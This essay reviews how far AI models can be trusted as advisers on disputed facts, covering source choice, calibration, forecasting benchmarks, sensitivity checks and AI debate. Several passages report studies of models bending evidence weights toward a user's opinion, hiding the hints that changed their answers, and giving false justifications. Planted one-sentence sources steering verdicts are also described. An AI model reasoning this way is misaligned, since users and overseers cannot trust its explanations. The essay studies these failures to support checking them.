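An AI model that searches the web chooses its evidence before weighing it. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Researchers wrote 2,100 questions from same-day reporting by six regional BBC services and collected 12,600 answers.

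The chatbots used very different sources. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, Gemini 3 Flash in 6.9%, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site, so these differences probably reflect the companies' legal and commercial decisions as much as the quality of their search tools.

The chatbots were also less accurate in Hindi, at 79%, than for the other BBC services, at 89% to 91%. Nine of the ten websites they cited most were mainly in English, although only one of the six BBC services is in English. Even for questions in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet.

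About a third of all the wrong answers came from a source that covered the same topic but gave different facts. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. One model found an English-language industry site that put the share at 10–12%, and answered 10%. The audit counts this as an error because the question came from the BBC article, but it doesn't establish which figure is right. In a contested dispute, two people who ask the same question in different languages could, without knowing it, get different verdicts because the model used different evidence.

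Small mistakes in a question also lowered accuracy. The tested models scored between 88% and 96% on the original questions from the US and Canada service, but when researchers inserted a false detail, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 19% and Grok 4's to 70%. Noticing the false detail didn't guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

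#### Planted sources and political disputes

Someone who wants to influence a model's verdict could publish a page for it to find, and the page might not need to contain much. In an experiment by Shapira and colleagues, invented experts and textbooks influenced the models more than the user did, even though each consisted of one sentence with no title, quotation or link. An answer returned by a lookup tool was particularly persuasive. The experiment didn't use real web pages, so it doesn't show how often planted ones succeed.

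A model may recognise the better source without relying on it. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B identified which of two sources had the better record 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records had no effect on its choices. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the records and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised the effect of a swap from 1 point to 64. An AI adviser's remark that a source is unreliable therefore doesn't show that it gave the source less weight.

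A model's developer may affect its estimates on political questions. As a check on their method, Botas and colleagues tested models on 50 claims that are politically sensitive in China. Models from Chinese and Western developers differed in the expected direction, but this doesn't show which models were closer to the truth.

### Whether the calculation produced the verdict

Changing an input can reveal whether a model chose its likelihood ratios to fit a verdict. If ten people knew the code to the safe instead of five, the verdict should fall from 69% to 50%. Suppose it stays at 69% and the door card's ratio rises from 6 to 13.5. Nothing about the door card has changed, so the model has probably adjusted the ratio to keep its verdict.

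Another way is to plant a hint. Suppose the user mentions suspecting the bookkeeper, and the verdict rises from 69% to 80%. An honest explanation would list the user's opinion as evidence. If the model instead left the opinion out and raised the door card's ratio to 10.7, the explanation would be misleading even though the arithmetic would still be correct.

Since 2023, researchers have studied AI models' written explanations by giving the models hints and altering their reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises early experiments by Turpin, Lanham and others, which found that models often wrote explanations to justify answers they had reached in some other way. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic planted hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

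In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the answers it influenced. When the hint was a user's opinion, they acknowledged it in an average of 53.9% of the resulting sycophantic answers. These rates are approximate, because different ways of classifying the same answers changed the overall figure by up to 13 points.

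The explanation a user reads may be less honest than the model's private thinking text. A keyword count found references to the hint in about 87.5% of thinking texts but only 28.6% of final answers. The first figure is probably too high, because a keyword can appear without any admission that the hint mattered, but the gap is very large. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also cites research on models' internal activity, which found that some models reach an answer early and then continue writing reasoning that doesn't affect it.

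### Why visible working still helps

A reader can check a calculation without knowing why the model wrote it. If the model gives the door card a ratio of 10.7, the reader can use the door records to find that it should be 6, whether the error came from a mistake or from sycophancy. Visible working also lets the reader see when a verdict doesn't follow from it. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports that sycophantic models often reach one conclusion in their reasoning and then give the opposite answer.

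If a program does the model's arithmetic, the displayed calculation actually produces the verdict, but the user's opinion can still influence the inputs.

That influence is hard to see when a model spreads it over many pieces of evidence. During a task, a user's tone shifted GLM-5.2's estimate as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7 would. Raising the ratios of ten pieces of evidence by 21% each has the same effect. The door card's ratio would go from 6 to 7.3, and hardly anyone would object. A reader who recomputes the estimate also can't include evidence that the model left out. Both problems are smaller if the user asks for the evidence and the ratios before sharing their own opinion.

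## What scores on settled questions show

Nobody can look up the origin of COVID-19, but every year we learn the answers to thousands of questions about elections, prices and wars. Anyone can then score the forecasts an AI made beforehand. The best AI systems now score about as well as expert human forecasters. It is much less clear how far these scores indicate reliability on disputes about the past.

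### Calibration curves and the Brier score

To check an adviser's calibration, group its answers by the probability it gave and count how many in each group came true. Here is an invented record of 100 answers:

| Stated probability | Answers | Came true | Share that came true | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 0.21 |

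A calibration curve plots the fourth column against the first. A perfectly calibrated adviser's points lie on the diagonal. This adviser's third point lies below the diagonal, so it is overconfident when it gives a probability of 90%.

The Brier score of an answer is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An answer of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. This adviser's average is 0.168. If it had said 75% instead of 90%, its average would have been 0.159, so overconfidence added only 0.009. Most of the score comes from the adviser's inability to tell which events within each group would happen.

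Calibration alone can't show whether a forecaster can tell which outcomes are more likely. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) gives the example of a sports market that puts every team's chance of winning at 50%. It is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict the winner. A market that named the winner with certainty and was wrong in 1% of games would be less well calibrated, but its Brier score would be 0.01 instead of 0.25.

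The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose an adviser believes that an event has probability $q$ but states $p$. The score it should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The last term is zero only if the adviser states what it believes. If it believes a claim is 70% likely to be true, its expected score is 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper. Using the plain difference instead of its square would reward exaggeration, because the expected score would be 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%.

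However, the Brier score is bad at detecting errors in extreme probabilities. An adviser that claims 99% confidence but is right 95% of the time overstates its odds by a factor of 5, which adds only $0.04^2 = 0.0016$ to its score. The logarithmic score penalizes such errors more, but *Automated Oracle* points out that a single wrong answer at 99% can dominate the result.

### AI models against expert forecasters

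ForecastBench scores AI systems on the probabilities they give for future events. Epoch AI notes that the systems can't have learned these outcomes in training. The benchmark compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of these, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16, so a real gap is more plausible for them.

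Some of the questions ask how a published data series will change, which suits an AI that can look up many base rates. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and more often concern one-off events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that superforecasters still led the nearest AI on this second group in April, by 80.3 to 75.8. Cassi's system has since ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on these questions too.

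Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024. The institute has to extrapolate from them and agrees that extrapolation gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Metaculus avoids this problem by having professional forecasters answer the same live questions as the AI systems. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points. Individual people still took the top four places and six of the top ten. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading another Metaculus contest, open to anyone, on 20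 August. He had written a year before that AI couldn't compete with the best people.

So rough parity seems right for this kind of question. But most of these systems combine several models with their own search tools, and a user is more likely to ask an ordinary chatbot. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) put ordinary models only about six months behind.

A more serious complaint about ForecastBench is that forecasters see the current market price on its market questions, so a system could score well by copying it. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), found that 442 of 527 forecasters had scored worse than the price they were shown. None, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten it. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, by the company Vaticinus Research (2026), found that leading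 models added almost no information to the price, while superforecasters did add some in the one human round available. Someone asking who emptied the office safe has no market price to give the adviser. Metaculus's result is better evidence here because Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots in its spring tournament.

### From forecasts to disputed past events

Even within forecasting, a good overall record can hide bad performance on one subject. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about a million forecasts from four platforms, in which events given a probability of $p$% happened about $p$% of the time. But *A Study from Tel Aviv University* (Blizovsky, 2026, in Hebrew) reports that the platforms overestimated the chances of events in military conflicts, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections. Prediction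 markets have also done worse than simple baselines on infectious diseases (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026, *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*).

Igoe and colleagues trained a model to judge biological hypotheses in two fields and tested it on a third. Its calibration carried over, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones didn't. If half the hypotheses in the new field were true, such a model might give each of them a probability of about 50%. Those estimates would be calibrated, but estimates like that wouldn't help much with a contested dispute.

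Calibration doesn't always carry over from one set of questions to another either. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), standard methods for correcting a model's probabilities made its calibration worse on 3,208 questions from a different platform, but a new method did not.

Disputes about the past are selected for being hard, which is one way they differ from forecasting questions. Suppose an adviser gives 90% to 1,000 answers and is right about 900 of them. If 1% of the questions it got right and 5% of those it got wrong become public disputes, it will have been right on 9 disputes and wrong on 5. Its accuracy on disputes is then 64%, even though it is well calibrated overall. A good adviser would lower its probability when it learned that informed people disagree, but a record made up mostly of undisputed questions doesn't show whether it does.

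Contested disputes also differ from tournament questions in their partisan sources. A typical question in Metaculus's spring tournament was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A forecaster can get such questions right for years without seeing evidence like the list of incidents that Lucia de Berk's accusers compiled.

Forecasters can also rely on the status quo. Metaculus's standard prompt tells bots that good forecasters give it extra weight because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is good for predicting next month's events, but it has no obvious equivalent for questions about a fire that has already happened.

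The likelihoods in a Bayesian verdict are also conditional probabilities, which ordinary forecasting questions don't test. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional forecasts (how probable one event is if another happens) than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test. Conditional forecasts concern the future, so they aren't quite the same as likelihoods, but the result is a reason not to assume that an AI that forecasts well also estimates likelihoods well.

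Finally, disputes often provide no feedback, so an adviser can keep making the same mistake unnoticed. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, lists feedback among several advantages the agencies' classified market had over conventional analysis. Its participants also chose which questions to answer and when to update.

Mandel mainly objects to how researchers scored the conventional reports. The reports were in words, so five analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. Those estimates had an average Brier score of 0.252, compared with 0.188 for the market. But the analysts' own forecasts, made before they read the reports, scored 0.194, about as good as the market. The reports may have scored badly partly because they were hard to turn into numbers. An adviser that states a probability at least avoids that problem.

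Someone must still decide what happened, and this can be difficult even in mathematics. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Eight had already been solved, three weren't clear true-or-false questions, and ChatGPT had stated two without one of their conditions.

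*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) may be the nearest thing to a test on past events. In it, AI models investigated cases to find the cause of a problem. On 64 test cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right cause 89% of the time but overstated its conclusion 55% of the time. GPT-6 Sol named the right cause 91% of the time and overstated its conclusion only 5% of the time, though it had also served as the teacher for other models in the study. Because the two models found the right cause about equally often, counting only right answers would have missed the difference in overstatement, which matters most to someone relying on a probability.

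### Back-testing on overturned convictions

Back-testing means giving a model an old question and comparing its answer with what is now known. To test it on disputes, one could give it the evidence from a trial whose verdict a court later overturned. Nobody seems to have published such a test. *Innocence Discovery Lab* describes using AI models to extract data from the files of wrongful convictions, not to judge guilt.

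Wrongful convictions could supply many test cases. Clio's *How Legal Technology is Changing the Path to Exoneration* cites a registry of nearly 4,000 in the United States since 1989. But a model that called every defendant innocent would get a perfect score on them, so the test would also need guilty defendants, and an upheld conviction doesn't prove guilt. The best cases would be those in which later DNA tests clearly pointed to guilt or innocence, but they aren't typical, since no DNA test could have settled, for example, whether Lucia de Berk's patients had been murdered.

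Comparing models with human jurors or judges doesn't solve this, because it doesn't show who was right when they disagree. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Jurors*, models gave a higher average probability of guilt than people did (64% against 59%) but returned guilty verdicts less often (21% of the time against 49%). In a mock trial described in UNC's *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (2025), three models acquitted a teenager in a case based on one in which a judge had convicted the defendant and an appeal court had upheld the conviction.

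The other danger is that the model learned the outcomes in training. If it has memorised how 40% of the cases ended and gets 75% of the others right, it will score 85%. Sally Clark's case is famous because her convictions were overturned, so a model that recognises it can give the right answer without using the evidence.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that this knowledge can improve models' forecasts even when their reasoning never mentions it. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), the instruction fails partly because models can't reliably tell when they learned something. Training helps more. *TEMPO* (2026) reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7% on tasks that included predicting legal outcomes.

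Changing the names in a case file would make the case harder to recognise, but the choice of question can also give the answer away. Researchers like to test on miscarriages of justice, so a model could learn to guess "innocent" without recognising the case. Search results can also reveal later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a date-restricted search that returned an article about how the Electoral College works, which was relevant only because of the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

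For forecasts, researchers can estimate how much leakage inflates a model's apparent accuracy. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compares a model's errors on questions settled before and after the end of its training data, using measures such as crowd forecasts to adjust for difficulty. Old criminal cases rarely have crowd forecasts to use in this way. The cleanest test would be to record a model's verdicts on open disputes now and check them once the disputes are settled, but few will be settled soon, and those may be the easier ones.

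### How many answers a record needs

Suppose an adviser says 99% each time but is really right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, the probability that it makes at most one error in 100 answers is

$$0.95^{100} + 100 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{99} \approx 0.037$$

or about 4%. An adviser that really is right 99% of the time does this well 74% of the time. A record of one error or none in 100 therefore favours the better adviser by about 20 to 1, which is good evidence. With only 20 answers, all correct, the ratio is 2.3.

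More extreme claims need far longer records. An adviser with a true accuracy of 97% would still answer 100 out of 100 questions correctly about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000, an adviser would have to answer about 3,000 questions without a mistake, or about 4,700 if it made one mistake. An adviser whose error rate was exactly 1 in 1,000 would usually fail this test, because it would make an average of three errors in 3,000 answers.

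Checking an adviser's claims of 99.9% confidence requires enough settled questions on which it claimed 99.9%. The spring Metaculus tournament scored 297 questions, but these covered all levels of confidence. In the COVID-19 debate, the judge Eric Stansifer gave odds of about 1,300 to 1 against a lab leak, and Saar Wilf gave odds of 500 to 1 in favor of one. No person will ever judge enough similar disputes for a track record to justify odds like these. An AI model could answer thousands of questions in a day, but someone would have to know the correct answers to score them.

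Short records mislead at ordinary probabilities too. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket across 16 races. The Alaska race was still undecided, and if it went the other way the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. A single result could raise the superforecasters' score by a quarter. In all the races that Good Judgment singles out as successes, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket did. If these forecasts all rested on one judgement about the national mood, the 16 races provide much less evidence than 16 independent questions would.

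One remedy is to rank forecasters by a cautious estimate of their accuracy. *The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a database of the same name that uses the Wilson score, which rises with both the number of predictions and the share that came true. The lower limit of its 95% interval is 72% for someone who is right 10 times out of 10 and 89% for someone who is right 95 times out of 100.

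### Two views of a general record

The case for relying on a general record is that without one, a reader has to judge an adviser by how convincing its explanation sounds, and current models can all write a convincing explanation. An adviser that is badly overconfident about elections is also unlikely to be well calibrated about a murder. Forecasting tournaments include many one-off events, so doing well in them takes more than extending a trend.

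The opposing view is that a track record is an average, while a user wants to know about one question. Alexander gives the example of forecasters with excellent records who have underestimated AI progress year after year. Earlier in the summer of 2026, they put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year at only 5%. This weakness was visible in their record on AI questions but not in their general record, and nobody has a comparable record on laboratory leaks or murders in hospitals. Choosing which past questions to judge an adviser by is therefore another reference class problem, this time about the adviser instead of the event.

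I think the first view is right about choosing an adviser and the second about how far to trust its number. A reader can allow for both in the same way as for model error. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the adviser's record carries over to the dispute, and that its answer is right only 60% of the time if it doesn't (both figures are guesses). An answer of 95% should then count as

$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.845$$

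or about 85%. An answer of 99.9% would count as 88%, and even certainty would count as only 88%. Another thousand questions about elections could show that the adviser's 99.9% is accurate there, but they would do little to raise the 70%.

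## How to check a verdict when the truth is unknown

Testing an adviser on more elections would reveal little about its verdict on a theft or an epidemic, but a reader can test the verdict itself without knowing the right answer. These tests can show that a verdict is fragile or inconsistent, though a verdict that passes them all can still be wrong.

### Changing the inputs

Sensitivity analysis means varying the inputs to a calculation within reasonable limits and seeing how much the answer changes. In the office theft, prior odds of 1 to 4 and likelihood ratios of 6, 3 and 1/2 gave a 69% probability that the bookkeeper took the money. Doubling all three ratios gives 95%, and halving them gives 22%.

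Working backwards to find the value at which the verdict flips is often more useful. The posterior odds that the bookkeeper is guilty are 2.25 to 1, so any change that divides them by more than 2.25 makes innocence more likely.

| Input | Value used | Value at which the verdict flips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people who knew the code | 5 | 10 |
| Probability of her card opening the building if she is innocent | 10% | 22.5% |
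| Probability of the cash payment if she is innocent | 5% | 11% |
| Probability of no fingerprints if she is guilty | 40% | 18% |

People who know the office can judge these values without mathematics. But the table changes only one input at a time, and smaller errors in several inputs can together flip the verdict.

Large Bayesian networks have the same problem. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2012) describes software that finds which changes to a network's probabilities would push a conclusion past a chosen threshold. Checking changes to one probability at a time is easy, because every joint probability in the network is a linear function of it. But this leaves out changes to several probabilities at once.

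*Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and colleagues, 2018) applies sensitivity analysis to a real murder case. A Rotterdam court had convicted a man of killing his wife on a walk in 2011. On appeal, the defence presented evidence that another man had committed similar murders in the area. The four researchers built a network in about 26 combined hours, then varied the main prior probabilities across the range either side might consider reasonable. Guilt remained probable, but its probability was generally below 95%. They could therefore conclude fairly firmly, despite the uncertain inputs, that the evidence in their model fell short of a 95% standard.

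Sensitivity analysis can't detect a missing hypothesis. The Simonshaven network included only the husband and the other man as possible killers, because the defence had suggested nobody else. Varying its probabilities could not have revealed a third suspect.

#### Checking what the inputs imply

Probabilities that each look reasonable can have consequences their authors never intended. In *Casing the Joint*, Van Leeuwen and Hampson (2026) checked for this in their own 51-node network of a Dutch supermarket robbery. They calculated the likelihood ratio the network implied for each item of evidence, then added the items in the order they had emerged and tracked how the probability of guilt changed.

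The largest ratio, 141, was for the testimony of a witness who had at first recognised only the robber's accent. After hearing who the defendant was, she identified the robber as her former partner. Van Leeuwen and Hampson thought her identification deserved much less weight, but in their network it raised the probability of guilt from 78% to 99.8%. A ratio of 5 would have raised it to 95%. The evidence about the defendant's gun had a ratio of 1, so it had no effect, which they hadn't intended either.

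Adding the items in order also showed that some were not independent. Three items about the car had likelihood ratios of 7, 12 and 14 when assessed separately, which would multiply to 1,176 if the items were independent. Together, they raised the probability of guilt only from 73% to 89%, a likelihood ratio of about 3.

When a network's output conflicts with its modellers' expectations, either could be wrong. This was also a single case, checked by the people who had modelled it. Still, the checks take little effort, and an AI adviser could easily show the running total after each item of evidence.

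### Asking for the whole and the parts

Suppose a user asks how likely it is that each of the five people took the money, using a separate conversation for each person. If the adviser answers 69% for the bookkeeper and 15% for each of the others, the total is 129%. Scaling the answers to total 100% reduces the bookkeeper's probability to 53%. The discrepancy is a warning that the user would probably miss if they asked all five questions in one conversation.

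In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ran a large test of this kind on 15 models. They asked each model 14 overlapping questions about a stock's return on the next trading day and calculated the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. One model gave probabilities of 40% and 38.33% for two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 81.67% for the two combined. Betting on each range and against the two combined guarantees a profit of 1.1% of the total stake.

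The average guaranteed profit was about 100 times as large for the least coherent model as for the most coherent one. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91). Coherence therefore seems useful for choosing between models. It is much weaker evidence that a single verdict is correct, since a perfectly coherent answer can still be wrong.

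Asking GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, all 14 questions at once removed nearly all of its incoherence. Asking the same question five times and averaging the answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times. Adding irrelevant remarks made the model less coherent, in some cases about ten times less. Even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" had a detectable effect. A user could repeat a question with a remark like that and see whether the verdict changes.

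Correcting inconsistent probabilities may not make them more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested older models on ten rules of probability. Violations of some rules, such as those for conditional probabilities, were closely correlated with forecasting accuracy, while violations of others were only weakly correlated with it. When they adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy some of the rules, the forecasts became no more accurate and no more consistent with the other rules. An adviser that rescales its probabilities to add up to 100% without telling the user may therefore hide a sign that they are unreliable without making them more accurate.

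A large gap between the whole and the parts has some value as a warning on questions about evidence. In Potash's tests, direct answers with a large gap had errors two to five times as large as those with a small gap.

### Building the analysis again without seeing the first

In a blind replication, several people or models each build their own analysis without seeing the others' numbers. Scott Alexander suggested doing this in Astral Codex Ten with five people trained by Saar Wilf.

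Comparing blind, independent estimates would show how much of a verdict comes from the evidence and how much from whoever chose the inputs. Nobody seems to have tried this on a contested dispute. The six estimates of the origin of COVID-19 weren't blind, because they all followed the same debate. Van Leeuwen and Hampson based their network on two built independently, but then chose the probabilities together.

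Repeating only the calculation can expose errors. In *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios*, Keppens (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a complete network about traces transferred between a suspect and a victim. Investigators had already found the victim's traces on the suspect, and the model had to work out how much the suspect's traces on the victim added. The correct likelihood ratio was about 18. In 100 runs, a little over half of the answers were correct, and nearly all the rest were about 390, which is the ratio if the earlier finding is ignored.

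A user who asked once would have had almost an even chance of getting an answer more than 20 times too large. Averaging the 100 answers would have given roughly 200, which is also wrong. When answers fall into two clusters like this, it is better to find out what separates them than to average them.

Agreement between models is harder to interpret, because models often make the same mistakes even when different companies built them. Giving each model a different search engine might help, because then they wouldn't all start from the same documents.

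### Letting each side attack the inputs

In an opposed review, one side looks for every reason a likelihood ratio is too high, and the other looks for every reason it is too low. This is a good way to find missing explanations, because someone whose job is to defend the bookkeeper will soon ask who else could have used her card.

The closest experimental evidence comes from debates in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning two copies of GPT-4o that took opposite sides. For comparison, they questioned a single adviser that argued for an assigned answer, and that answer was correct about half the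 time.

Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly with a single adviser, from 61.4% to 60.0%. When a persuasive adviser argued for the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, only 49% of them kept the right answer.

Debate helped people choose the right answer more often, but they were still overconfident, especially when they reported confidence above 80%. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after the single adviser. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

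In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments before human judges, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and a single adviser again didn't help. The improvement was large, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% that guessing would give.

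Combining the judges' separate votes worked better. When weighted by confidence, the combined votes were right 65.3% of the time after the debate, up from 45.8% before it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

AI judges benefited much less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of the small model Gemma 3 4B from 72% to 48%. Most models showed no significant change. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. So people who vote separately seem to be the best judges for an opposed review.

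These experiments asked people to choose between two statements with known answers. Nobody seems to have tested whether debate makes likelihood ratios more accurate. The two sides may also be unequally matched. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found the effect stated in its title, so if a model already believes the wrong answer, the wrong side gets the more persuasive debater, even when both debaters are copies of the same model.

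Human debates have a similar weakness, since they can favor a debater with an exceptional memory, like Peter Miller. After losing the COVID-19 debate, Wilf wanted future ones to be in writing, with more feedback from the judges along the way. These changes would reduce that advantage and also suit AI debaters.

### What the adviser should disclose

A reader can repeat these checks only if the adviser keeps a record of what it did. The record should include:

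- the hypotheses, fixed before weighing the evidence, with the date and reason for any later change
- every source, and which sources depend on each other
- evidence that the adviser found but left out, and why
- searches that found nothing
- the basis for each probability, whether data or a guess.

The exclusions are the easiest part to forget. If the adviser reports that the bookkeeper paid off a debt in cash, the reader needs to know whether anyone checked the other four people's debts.

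Software should record the searches and changes automatically, because models often leave out what influenced them when they explain an answer. Even a perfect record can't include evidence that the adviser never found. No one seems to have published a test of whether disclosure makes AI verdicts more accurate.

### What forensic science requires

*5.14 Robustness*, a guide from the Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science in Dundee, treats a likelihood ratio as more robust if it stays fairly stable in a sensitivity analysis and is also well calibrated. *A practical treatment of sensitivity analyses in activity level evaluations* (2024) gives forensic scientists worked examples and an application for sensitivity analysis. Checking calibration requires cases with known answers.

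In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code, in force since October 2023, requires laboratories to validate their methods. The international standard ISO 21043 gained parts on interpretation and reporting in 2025. To validate a method that produces likelihood ratios, a laboratory runs it on samples of known source that resemble those in real cases.

A common score for the results is the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

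$$C = \frac{1}{2}\left[\text{average of } \log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{LR}\right) \text{ when } H \text{ is true} \;+\; \text{average of } \log_2(1+LR) \text{ when } H \text{ is false}\right]$$

A lower score is better, and a method that always gives a ratio of 1 scores 1. Suppose a method gives a ratio of 100 for every true match and for 10% of false ones, and 1/100 for the other false ones. It scores 0.35. If it gave 10 and 1/10 instead, it would score 0.30, because the data don't justify a ratio as high as 100.

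An AI adviser can't fully meet this standard for a verdict on an epidemic's origin, because there is no set of similar epidemics with known origins. Passing a sensitivity analysis meets only half of the standard.

Bozza, Taroni and Aitken argue that people can assign a probability without frequency data, because a probability expresses what someone knows. They want experts to provide the likelihood ratio and courts to set the prior odds, with a sensitivity analysis to show how the choice of prior affects the result. This makes the prior easier to inspect, but not necessarily correct.

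The same division would work well for an AI adviser. In the office theft, the three ratios multiply to 9. The adviser could report that figure and explain that it gives a probability of 69% if five people knew the code, 50% if ten did and 32% if twenty did. The user, who probably knows more about the office, could then choose which case applies.

### Whether readers understand the number

Many readers will misjudge a ratio of 9. In *The Expression and Interpretation of Uncertain Forensic Science Evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) gave about 900 people a summary of a theft trial with expert evidence of varying strength. People changed their beliefs much less than Bayes' theorem required. When the evidence weakly supported guilt, many became less convinced that the defendant was guilty, perhaps because they had expected stronger evidence. This drop happened mostly when the expert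 used words instead of numbers.

Verbal labels also hide large differences. On the Dutch scale that Van Leeuwen and Hampson used, a ratio of 14 for the phone signal and a ratio of 90 for the robber's gait both count as "more probable". Starting from even odds, these ratios give probabilities of 93% and 99%. A reader could take "more probable" to mean that guilt is more probable than innocence, when it means that the evidence is more probable if the suspect is guilty than if the suspect is innocent. An adviser should give the number along with the label, and show the resulting probability for at least two different priors.

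A confident explanation can lead readers to rely too much on an answer. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read models' usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations increased people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Wording explanations to match the model's own confidence reduced the problem.

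In Keppens's experiment, when GPT-5.4 gave a ratio of 390 instead of 18, it sometimes stated that the earlier finding had made no difference to its answer, then gave a false reason why the finding shouldn't matter. A reader who didn't know the correct ratio would have had little reason to doubt that explanation.

Keppens fixed this by giving the model the exact ratio and the probabilities behind it, calculated by a program. All 100 answers were then correct in each of four test cases. With these figures, the model also gave a good explanation of the result, which was that the earlier finding already made contact between the two people more probable, so the new one added less. When Keppens suggested that the suspect was now 18 times more likely to be guilty, a version of the prosecutor's fallacy, the model's reply corrected the error.

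In another case, the evidence was a defendant's previous offences, discovered after a jury had acquitted him. The ratio was 0.66, so the offences slightly favoured innocence: if he was innocent, his record may be why he was charged. The model often explained this counterintuitive result properly only when it was also told how each part of the network influenced the others. Keppens checked that the explanations were correct but didn't test whether readers understood them.

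### A worked protocol

Here is how the checks could fit together for the office theft. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and the results below are invented.

1. Write down the hypotheses and the decision that depends on the answer. In this case, the employer will dismiss the bookkeeper only if the probability of guilt is at least 95%.
2. Collect the same records for all five people, and list the sources, exclusions and dependencies.
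3. Have five separate analyses estimate the inputs, using models from several companies. None of them sees another's numbers or the employer's opinion. A program does the arithmetic.
4. Find the values at which the verdict flips, and compare the direct answer with the answer built from its parts.
5. Have two models attack and defend each input, while three people judge the arguments separately.
6. Recalculate with the inputs that survive.

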